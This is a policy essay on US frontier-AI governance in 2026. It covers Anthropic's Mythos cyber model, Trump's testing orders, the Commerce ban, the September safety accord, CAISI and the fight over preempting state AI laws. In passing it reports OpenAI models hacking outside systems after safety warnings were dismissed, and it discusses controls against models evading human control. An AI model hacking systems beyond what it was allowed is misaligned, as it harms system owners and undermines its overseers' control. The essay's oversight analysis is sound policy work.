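Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. The model is unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Banks, hospitals and power companies all run on software with undiscovered flaws, and the shortage of people skilled enough to find those flaws has partly protected these institutions. A model that can search thousands of programs at once removes much of that protection.

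The same skill is very useful for defence, since a company can repair any flaw it finds before attackers do. Who gets the model first therefore matters a great deal, and Anthropic gave Mythos only to a small group of companies so that they could fix their systems. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, urgently summoned the heads of Wall Street firms to warn them about the model.

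The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to let more companies use Mythos, citing security as its main reason. Platformer reports that the White House also doubted Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both those companies and the government, but Anthropic denied it had a shortage. Despite the opposition, Anthropic had given another 150 organisations access by 2 June.

Mythos frightened people who had never been persuaded by talk of extinction. A finance minister could worry about a criminal using the model to break into a bank without having a view on superintelligence or believing that an AI has goals of its own. Andreessen had accepted in 2023 that criminals could misuse AI, but denied that this justified new rules for developers.

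In early May, Google, Microsoft and Musk's xAI said they would give the government early access to their models, which CAISI would review. Most leading American developers had now agreed to some testing before release. The New York Times reported that officials were also discussing a formal review process, possibly similar to one in Britain. Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, described this as the quiet revival of a Biden-era idea that Trump's officials had mocked. That description is fair, but the closest precedent is AISI's 2024 agreements, because Biden's order required companies to report their test results but not to hand over a model.

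### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

Mythos arrived during a legal fight between Anthropic and the government. The Pentagon had asked Anthropic to change its contract to allow "all lawful use" of its models. Anthropic refused because it wanted to keep its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The administration responded by trying to designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers whose products an enemy might sabotage.

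The Pentagon reasonably argues that elected governments, not software companies, should decide how the military uses lawful tools. Anthropic's usual answer would be that a seller can set terms and a buyer can go elsewhere. Ending the contract would have been consistent with both positions. The label went much further. It marks the supplier as potentially dangerous for other contractors to use, though nobody had accused Anthropic of working for an enemy.

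Mythos made the designation of Anthropic look even stranger. By May, according to Platformer, some officials were phasing out Anthropic's models over six months while others were trying to give agencies more access to them. The administration was still defending the designation in court.

The quarrel also reached CAISI. In April the administration hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run it, but he was gone within a week. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that officials pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic. If the report is right, they removed a director who understood frontier models in the same month that the government realized it needed that expertise.

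### The cancelled signing of 21 May

Trump was due to sign an order on model testing at an Oval Office ceremony on 21 May 2026, with executives from several AI companies watching. The draft would have asked developers to share their most advanced models with the government up to 90 days before release. Sacks and others objected, and Trump called off the ceremony. According to O'Brien, Trump told reporters that America was ahead of China and everyone else, and that he would do nothing to endanger its lead.

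He signed a new version on 2 June, without a ceremony. It gave the government at most 30 days, which O'Brien notes was less than some in the industry had expected.

The difference between 30 and 90 days matters commercially. At the pace Epoch AI measured in September, about 14 points a year on its index, the frontier moves

- 14 × 30 ÷ 365 = about 1.2 points in 30 days;
- 14 × 90 ÷ 365 = about 3.5 points in 90 days.

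A 90-day wait would have erased most of the five-point margin by which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 set its record in November, and a 30-day wait about a quarter of it. Participation was to be voluntary, so a company that waited could fall behind one that did not. Sacks's side therefore had a valid objection to the draft, but it is also an argument for making every company wait, since none would lose ground to the others if all waited equally long.

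### The order of 2 June

*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, explains Trump's order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" to the firm's clients. Much of the order concerns the government's own defences. Agencies had 30 or 60 days to strengthen their systems, hire specialists and help small operators such as rural hospitals and community banks. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials could check reported software flaws and decide which to fix first. Trump also told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

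The part about frontier models works in four steps:

1. Within 60 days, agencies create a classified set of tests for advanced cyber ability and choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have reached that level, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and other officials.
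3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners" chosen together with the government, before a wider release.

The fourth step means the public could wait longer than 30 days, because the limit covers only the government's own access. The process formalises roughly what Anthropic had already done with Mythos.

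Trump distinguished this from regulation. The order states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new AI models. The White House wrote on social media that "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models" and said such oversight would chill free speech and innovation.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called the order an important step. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, also welcomed it, but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it an imperfect step in the right direction. He worried about the NSA director's power to decide which models deserved scrutiny and which partners got them early. Londoño thought officials could "weaponize" that power against a company they were in a dispute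 with, and gave Anthropic as the example.

### Compared with Biden's reporting duty

| | Biden's 2023 order | Trump's order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Compulsory, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary |
| Penalty for refusing | The act allows a fine or up to a year in prison for wilful refusal | None, though a company may lose favour with the government |
| Which models | Those above a published compute threshold, until Commerce wrote something better | Those above a classified level of cyber ability |
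| Who works out whether a model is covered | The developer, by counting operations | The director of the NSA |
| When it applies | From the planning of the training run | After training, shortly before release |
| What the government gets | Reports on training, security and test results | Access to the model itself |
| Dangers covered | Weapons, cyberattacks and evading human control | Cyberattacks |
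| Power to block a release | None | None |

Trump's order lets officials see more than Biden's did. A company's report may leave out a danger that its staff never thought to test for, but government testers with access to the model can look for themselves, as CAISI did with ChatGPT Agent. NSA staff also know things about foreign hackers that no company knows.

The order is weaker in most other respects. A developer can decline testing, and the order covers only one of the three dangers in Biden's definition, so it would not cover a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements.

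Timing is a less obvious weakness. Biden's requirement took effect when a company planned a large training run, and would have applied even if the company never sold the model. Trump's testing window opens shortly before a release, so a company that used a very capable model only internally, for example to do AI research, would never trigger it. This gap matters more now that Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly keep their strongest models in-house.

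Levi and colleagues found no penalties for staying out of the voluntary testing, but they warned that a company that did so might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts and getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources. Most of the large developers sell to the government, so they have a commercial reason to take part.

### The controls of June 2026

In June, within weeks of the administration disclaiming any power to license models, the Commerce Department used an obscure export-control directive against Anthropic. Сизов writes that this effectively forced the company to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. The ban had ended by June 30, when Lutnick said he was satisfied with Anthropic's security plans. The White House also asked OpenAI in June to delay the wide release of GPT-5.6.

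Export controls normally limit what a company sends abroad, but American law can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export. A company with customers and staff from dozens of countries may find it simplest to switch a model off for everyone, which is probably how an export rule came to affect Americans.

None of this contradicted the order of 2 June. Trump had written that nothing in *that order* authorised compulsory licensing, and the Commerce Department was using a different power. The distinction cannot have been much comfort to Anthropic, which had welcomed a voluntary process with a 30-day limit two weeks or a month earlier and now had to satisfy a cabinet secretary before it could sell its products again.

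Industry executives complained that this was worse than formal rules. An ordinary regulation has to identify in advance which products it covers and what their makers must do. The agency must explain itself and consider comments, and a company can ask a court to throw out a rule that makes no sense. A company facing a sudden directive has to guess what would satisfy the officials. Its customers are even worse off, because they may have built products on a model that suddenly becomes unavailable.

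The officials could reply that they had no formal rules to use and could not wait a year to write some. If Mythos was as dangerous as they believed, doing nothing would have been irresponsible. This defends acting quickly in June reasonably well, but it explains much less well why they had no rules, since Commerce had already proposed a reporting rule before Trump took office.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, responded in July by calling for an independent standards body for frontier AI. He wanted it to resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. This was an unusual request from the head of a leading developer. It came a few weeks after the government punished a competitor, and he may well have concluded that his company could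 be punished next.

### CAISI's decline

CAISI was built for this kind of work, but it had little to do with the June controls, according to 张 in *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数*. It was also not among the agencies the White House named in July when it launched Gold Eagle, a programme for coordinating the repair of software flaws. The programme looks very much like the clearinghouse in the June order.

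Chris Fall, who had replaced Burns, resigned that month without giving a reason. His resignation left federal AI oversight without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The director of NIST has since also done Fall's job.

*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press article published by ABC News (2026), states that by November the agency had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed. Members of Congress had been asking why since August. The agency's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain spends on its own institute. OpenAI had asked policymakers to increase the agency's funding, an unusual request from a company whose products it inspects.

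Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings that embarrass the industry, while others think closer ties to Trump might bring the agency more influence and money. Both could happen. Unless CAISI publishes its findings, outsiders have to take the White House's word for them. Publication would at least let outsiders compare the findings with what the models later did.

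### Coxon's resignation and Trump's "hoax"

In September, Trump dismissed safety warnings as a "hoax", though they came largely from inside the companies he was relying on to police themselves. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he warned that some developers believed AI could threaten human life by the end of the decade (ABC7 Los Angeles, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026).

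Two days earlier, Hallas (2026) had written in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* that Trump's dismissal of such concerns was leading him into conflict with industry leaders and Congress. Two weeks later, Trump partly reconciled with the industry. He never withdrew the "hoax" remark, but he asked the companies to show the public that their models were under control.

### The accord of 29 September

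On 29 September Trump had lunch at the White House with the leaders of the main AI companies, and they signed a short agreement. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which had made promises to Biden in 2023, did not sign.

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text. Each company promises to set up "four layers of controls and audits":

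1. Controls that monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned, during training and afterwards. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and stopping models from hacking or getting into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing.
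4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from everyone else.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. They accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Legally, it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to do them.

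The first layer again covers the danger of models evading human control, which Trump's advisers had left off the list in their Action Plan. In a document he signed a fortnight after his "hoax" remark, Trump asked developers to monitor the alignment of their models.

The fourth layer is also new, and it addresses the problem that an internal team is of little use if the executives it reports to ignore it. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed safety warnings from their own staff months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee gives the team someone else to warn, though a board can ignore warnings too.

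But none of the accord's four layers requires a company to give its results to the government or publish them, which is an important gap. Biden's 2023 voluntary commitments at least included a promise to publish what each system could and could not do.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Sacks and Amodei interpreted the accord in nearly opposite ways. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as if the matter were closed, while Amodei called the accord "a start".

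Academics were also divided. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced innovation with regulation. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of relying so much on self-policing when the consequences of failure were growing. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks. Sacks agrees with Pascal about liability but about almost none of his other points.

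### The task force and its December deadlines

Trump had promised to name someone to oversee the accord, and the job went to the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton. The force adopted its charter on 15 October. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, counts the force's 120 days from that date, which would put the end in mid-February 2027.

At its first meeting the group asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Sacks co-chairs, to report on AI risk in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with military uses; and "model control and accountability". Zuckerberg and Huang, who both signed the accord, sit on the council, so they will help advise the government on the risks of their own products. Both know a great deal about the subject, as do many people who do not own AI companies.

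The September text had no dates in it. On 3 December the group met the six companies and agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out. By 31 December 2026 each company is to

- form its internal safety team;
- hire an outside auditor;
- announce a timetable for its technical controls.

It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. It will also "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee by then, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

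These steps are useful and, for a government, quick. But Stan notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order is also a little odd, because the companies must hire auditors a month before they are required to have any standards for the auditors to check.

Pre-release testing of AI models may also lack safeguards that financial auditing has. An accountant checks a company's books against rules the company did not write. In 2002, after the Enron scandal, Congress decided that this was not enough and created a board to inspect the accountants. The AI companies will choose their own auditors and write their own minimum standards, and the administration has not said how it will check whether they keep their commitments.

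### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel AI companies to provide information. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation, begun in the summer, of possible consumer-protection violations. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the commission wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could be costly and could change how it designs its models.

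The FTC needed no new law for this, because Congress long ago gave it power over unfair or deceptive business practices. That power could also make the September accord more enforceable than it seems. The commission has often acted against companies that broke promises in their privacy policies, on the theory that a false promise deceives customers. A company that falsely tells the public it has an independent auditor might face the same kind of case. Such a case would be weak if the company had merely missed a deadline.

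Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force and attended the December meeting. He is therefore negotiating voluntary commitments with companies he is investigating. This may make the companies more cooperative, but it also makes it harder for them to know whether he is acting as a partner or as an enforcer. Anthropic has the most reason to be unsure, given the Pentagon's label and the June ban.

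### Whether voluntary review is lighter than regulation

Voluntary review is less of a burden for most developers than mandatory review would be. A startup whose model is far below the NSA's secret threshold doesn't have to file anything or wait for anyone. A larger company can legally refuse to take part. Informal cooperation can also be quick, and companies may volunteer information that no regulator would have known to ask for. For example, while testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) says they told the government before anyone else.

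For a frontier developer the comparison is closer. If a company releases three major models a year and a formal rule makes it hold each for 30 days, it waits 90 days a year. The June ban on Anthropic's models lasted less than a month, so measured in days, the formal rule is about three times as burdensome. But the company can plan for those 90 days, and its customers can keep using the old model in the meantime. A ban without warning stops sales that have already begun and may send customers to a competitor for good. Biden's order, which the tech right considered a threat to innovation, did not take any models off the market.

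Discretion also favours companies with friends in Washington, as the tech right's own theory of regulatory capture suggests. The theory holds that large companies do well wherever success depends on influencing officials. Anthropic could at least get its security plans in front of the commerce secretary, which a company of twenty people probably could not do. A published rule that exempts small companies is much harder to exploit through connections than a private conversation about what would make an official comfortable.

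There is a good reason to keep some of the criteria secret. If the NSA published its cyber tests, developers could train their models to pass them, and attackers would learn which abilities the agency worries about most. That reason doesn't extend to the procedure, so the government could keep the tests classified and still publish which kinds of model it reviews, who decides, how long a review can last and how a company can appeal.

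The June order does part of this by naming the NSA's director as the decision-maker and limiting the government's access to 30 days. But the Commerce Department did not act under that order when it forced Anthropic to withdraw its models.

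## The attempt to stop state AI laws

While federal officials tested models by agreement, several states passed laws that AI companies had to obey. These laws were harder for the tech right to remove than Biden's order, which Trump ended with one line, because no president can repeal a state law.

### Why the contest moved to the states

States would probably have kept legislating whoever won in 2024. Biden's order had not displaced any state law, and California's legislature passed SB 1047 while the order was still in force. But the order's revocation gave states a stronger reason to act, because after January 2025 no federal rule required developers to tell anyone about a dangerous model, and Congress was not close to writing one. *Trump's Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws* (Schmidt, 2026) attributes the states' activity to the lack of a comprehensive federal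 law.

Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* counted nearly 100 state AI laws and nearly 1,000 pending bills in mid-2025. Few of them concerned frontier models, and many dealt with deepfakes, hiring software or chatbots that talk to children. Most bills never reach a governor, so the number of pending bills exaggerates what companies were facing.

Federal law can displace, or preempt, state law because the Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over conflicting state law. Congress can preempt state law by passing a statute, or an agency can do so by issuing a regulation if Congress has given it power over the subject. Separately, a court can strike down a state law that violates the Constitution.

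*Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) explains that a president can tell federal officials to look for ways to weaken state AI laws, but generally cannot override those laws by executive order. Opponents of the state laws therefore had to persuade Congress or win in court, and the tech right tried Congress first.

### The ten-year moratorium

On 11 May 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee released its part of Trump's tax and spending bill. According to Nextgov/FCW's *House budget bill would put 10-year pause on state AI regulation* (2025), the text would have stopped states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" for ten years. The ban also covered automated decision systems, so it would have blocked laws on facial recognition and on automated decisions in hiring and housing, as well as laws on frontier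 models. It exempted laws that apply to AI in the same way as to everything else, such as laws against fraud. The House passed the whole bill by 215 votes to 214, according to Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*.

Republicans put the moratorium in a budget bill because most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and Republicans had 53. Bills passed through a special procedure, budget reconciliation, need only a simple majority, but under the Byrd Rule senators can't use it for measures that are mainly about something other than the budget. A ban on state laws neither raises nor spends money, so the House text would almost certainly have failed that test.

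Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, got round the problem by making the moratorium a condition of funding. He offered states another $500 million through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal fund for high-speed internet, but a state that wanted a share would have to pause its AI laws. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted this version.

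Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Republicans of holding the full $42 billion hostage. Bullock reads the final drafts more narrowly, as putting a state's other broadband money at risk only if it chose to take some of the new $500 million. Divided equally among the 56 states and territories in the programme, the new money comes to about $8.9 million each. California could easily have turned that down and kept all its AI laws. To satisfy the Senate's rules, Cruz had replaced a ban with a conditional offer of money, which the big states most likely to regulate frontier models could most easily refuse.

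The moratorium still had powerful supporters. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) lists David Sacks and Michael Kratsios among them, and describes the measure as the top priority of big technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. Their support complicates the argument that the moratorium would protect startups, though large companies and startups can dislike the same law.

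The opposition was unusually broad. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from Cantwell's side, reports that 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the measure, as did groups as far apart politically as the Heritage Foundation and the Center for American Progress. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, a press secretary in Trump's first term, led the governors.

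### The failed compromise and the 99 to 1 vote

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was worried that the moratorium would block state laws on children's online safety and privacy. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to cut it from ten years to five and to exempt some of those laws. But their text exempted a law only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A company could have argued in court that nearly any effective law imposed such a burden.

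Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day. In a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium from Bill*, she warned that the provision could let big technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She also wrote that Congress could not block state laws until it had passed federal ones, such as the Kids Online Safety Act, so her objection was to the lack of federal protections rather than to preemption itself.

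Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*.

The idea was more popular in the Senate than the result suggests, since Cruz himself voted to remove the provision he had written. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the provision's other supporters expected to lose and had no reason to go on record against children's safety. The budget bill passed later that day by 51 to 50, with Vance breaking the tie, so one more Republican defection would have defeated it. The moratorium probably had dozens of Republican supporters, but few were willing to risk the bill's tax cuts for it.

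### The defence bill

Republican leaders tried again in the autumn. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported in November that Republicans were circulating preemption language. Trump publicly asked them to put a single federal standard in the defence bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so members often attach measures to it that might not pass alone.

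The Center for American Progress (2025) pointed out that month that this route avoided the Byrd Rule but brought back the 60-vote requirement. With 53 seats, Republicans needed at least seven Democrats even if every Republican voted yes. They didn't get them, and Congress left preemption out of the bill, its second refusal in six months.

### The order of 11 December 2025

By then a draft executive order had leaked. It attacked California's SB 53 by name, dismissed worries about catastrophic risk as "purely speculative", and blamed such laws on advocates of a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy". That phrase closely resembles what Sacks had written about Anthropic a month earlier.

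Trump signed a milder version on 11 December, with Sacks and Cruz beside him. The final text mentions neither SB 53 nor catastrophic risk, though Bullock found the instructions to officials almost unchanged. The White House text gives three complaints about state laws. Fifty sets of rules make compliance difficult, "particularly for start-ups". Some laws force companies to build ideological bias into their models, and some regulate what happens in other states. Trump told

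- the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days to challenge state laws in court;
- the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days;
- Commerce to deny some broadband money to states on that list, and other agencies to consider doing the same with their own grants;
- the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting standard that would override state ones;
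- the FTC to explain within 90 days when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state law;
- Sacks and Kratsios to draft a law for Congress.

Trump gave Sacks a role in all six, mostly by requiring officials to consult him. This is the clearest case of a member of the tech right getting formal influence over AI policy across the government. Sacks left his post as czar about two weeks after the 90-day deadlines, before most of what followed.

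Trump also told Sacks and Kratsios that their proposed law should not override state rules on child safety, data-centre construction and states' own use of AI. Bullock notes that this exemption covers only the proposal to Congress, so the Justice Department could still challenge a child-safety law. Many people had taken the exemption as a promise to protect those laws.

### Lawsuits against the states

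The task force's main constitutional argument came from a16z. In September 2025 the firm argued that some state AI laws excessively burden trade between states. This argument relies on the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that courts infer from Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce. It limits how much states may interfere with that commerce, even when Congress has passed no law.

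The Supreme Court narrowed that idea in 2023. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, and pork producers complained that this made farmers in other states change how they raised pigs. The Court ruled against the producers, and Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that state laws are generally valid unless they deliberately favour businesses in the state over outsiders. SB 53 doesn't do that, and several of the companies it covers are based in California.

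Supporters of the a16z argument prefer a 1970 case about Arizona cantaloupes, in which the court struck down a law because its burden on commerce was "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. They argue that New York's RAISE Act, a frontier-safety law like SB 53, will do little for safety. They may be right, but the elected legislators who passed it disagreed, and Bullock doubts that a federal judge would overrule them on a question of policy. His analysis of the frontier laws is persuasive, though he accepts that the task force might defeat some other state law.

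In August 2026 the Justice Department supported xAI, a company owned by Elon Musk, another member of the coalition. xAI had sued over Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which use AI to turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images. The department filed in the case while a federal judge was considering whether to suspend the law (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026). It did not sue Minnesota itself. *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (Raw Story, 2026) describes the filing as a statement of interest, which lets the government give its view in somebody else's case.

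Minnesota's ban has little to do with frontier models or with the tech right's case for lighter rules on developers. It is also strange for the president to oppose it, since in May 2025 he signed tougher federal penalties for sharing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. The department may still have a sound legal objection, because a law with a good purpose can be too broad. But the case politically helps those who think preemption is mainly a favour to companies.

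### The list and the broadband money

The list of onerous laws was supposed to guide much of the rest of the effort. According to The Next Web (2026), the Commerce Department published it on the March deadline and singled out laws in Colorado, California and New York. No other outlet seems to have reported this, so the claim deserves some caution.

Bullock thought the funding threat was the part of the order most likely to change what states did. By his estimate, it applied to more than $21 billion in BEAD money that states had hoped to spend on something other than building networks. He quoted two commentators who had pointed out during the moratorium fight that small conservative states need broadband money badly, while California and New York can "afford to take a pass". The threat therefore puts the most pressure on states that were less likely to pass strict AI laws anyway.

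It is unclear whether the government can lawfully withhold the money. Congress set the formula for dividing it and did not mention AI. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island rejected a similar attempt by the Transportation Department to make grants depend on help with immigration enforcement. But a judge hearing a case under BEAD's statute can overturn the broadband agency's decisions only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. Even a state that eventually wins could wait years for its money.

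States were still waiting for about $20 billion in rural broadband funds on 30 June, more than three months after the order's deadline for funding conditions, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). Arielle Roth, who runs the broadband agency, promised guidance "this summer". In early September the agency assigned some of the money to homes and businesses that still lacked service. A day later it said more guidance on other uses was not coming right away (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026).

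California shows how such conditions can work, although its conditions concerned telecoms, not AI. The state had until 1 November to accept $1.42 billion to build broadband. Dayen (2026), in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*, warned that if California took the money, it would lose the power to enforce its internet regulations for 14 years. California took it, and Neenan (2026), in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*, reported that the state still wanted to enforce those rules. The commentators seem too confident that rich states can ignore this kind of pressure, since even California would not give up the money.

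### The two commissions

The FCC had the weaker legal position of the two commissions. Congress gave it authority over telecommunications services, which do not include AI models. Lawrence Spiwak, a lawyer who strongly supports preemption, concluded after studying the precedents that the FCC was "highly unlikely" to succeed.

The FTC's two commissioners approved a nine-page proposal on 1 July 2026, sixteen weeks late. Under the proposal, as summarised in Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a company that secretly steers its model away from what users reasonably expect, for example towards an ideological goal, might be breaking the federal ban on deceptive practices. If a state law required such steering, a company could not obey both that law and the federal ban, so the federal ban would override the state law.

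PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) identifies Colorado as the main target. In 2024 the state passed a law requiring companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in important decisions such as hiring. Trump attacked the law by name in his December order. Colorado has since replaced it, but the FTC objected to the new version too.

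The argument has a gap, because Colorado's original law prohibited only discrimination that was already unlawful, and Bullock could find nothing in it that required a model to produce a false answer. A company can also avoid deceiving its customers by telling them how it has adjusted the model. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said in its comments (EFF 2026) that the commission cannot override state laws that Congress has left in place. It also objected to letting federal officials decide which AI outputs are accurate.

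Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that the proposal is guidance. It would not bind anyone directly, so a company that wanted to escape a state law would still have to convince a court.

### Pressure on Republican states

The White House also put direct pressure on Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah, which MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) lists as one of the administration's three main tactics. Republican legislators have much more to lose from a quarrel with Trump than Democratic legislators in California do.

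The laws that have passed fit that pattern. The main state laws on frontier safety are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and Democrats run all three states. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act just over a week after Trump's December order, and Illinois enacted SB 315 the following July.

Six months after the order, Levy (2026) found in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that states were increasingly regulating AI, though more cautiously. Lawmakers had retreated from sweeping bills, such as those making developers responsible for bias, and were writing narrower ones. Levy attributes the retreat to governors who had vetoed or derailed the earlier bills because they feared harming the industry. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 more than a year before Trump's order, so the order cannot be the only cause of the retreat.

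### One company under three state laws

An example helps in judging Trump's complaint about a patchwork. A developer with $600 million in annual revenue that trains a frontier model and sells it nationwide would have been subject to SB 53 since January 2026, and would be subject to the New York and Illinois laws from the start of 2027. All three laws focus on large frontier developers, and California and New York both set the threshold at $500 million in revenue.

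Each state requires the company to publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks. The company can publish a single document for all of them if it covers everything each state requires. New York also requires large developers to register with the state. California protects employees who report dangers, and the company can give the same protection to staff everywhere.

California and New York differ most in their rules for reporting incidents. Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 4 January 2027 the company discovers an incident serious enough to report under both laws.

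- New York gives it 72 hours, until 9 a.m. on Thursday 7 January.
- California gives it 15 days, until Tuesday 19 January.

One state's deadline is five times as long as the other's, but the two do not conflict, because a company that reports to both states by the shorter deadline meets both. California is stricter when people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and requires the company to alert the authorities within 24 hours. The company can again meet both states' deadlines by following the shorter one.

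Only Illinois requires an outside audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual outside audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Developers will have to pay for these audits because of one state's law, but neither of the other two states forbids them. The six companies that signed Trump's September accord have promised to hire outside auditors anyway.

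California can fine the company up to $1 million for a violation. New York's limit is also $1 million for a first violation and rises to $3 million for later ones. If the company reports an incident to neither state, it could pay up to $2 million for a single mistake. This duplication is arguably unfair, but $2 million is only a third of 1 per cent of the company's revenue.

The company can obey one state's law without breaking another's, but the laws overlap, so it has to file some extra forms and could face a second fine. States have also reduced the differences by copying each other. New York's legislature passed a harsher bill, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, and Hochul brought it much closer to California's law before signing it.

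The patchwork could become more expensive. If all 50 states eventually passed such laws, and each one cost this company another $1 million a year in separate work, the total would be $50 million, or about 8 per cent of its revenue. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, it would be 0.1 per cent. A real patchwork would therefore burden developers just above the threshold the most and the largest ones very little, as the tech right's theory of regulatory capture predicts. But so far most of the work done for one state is useful in another, whereas this example assumes that none of it is.

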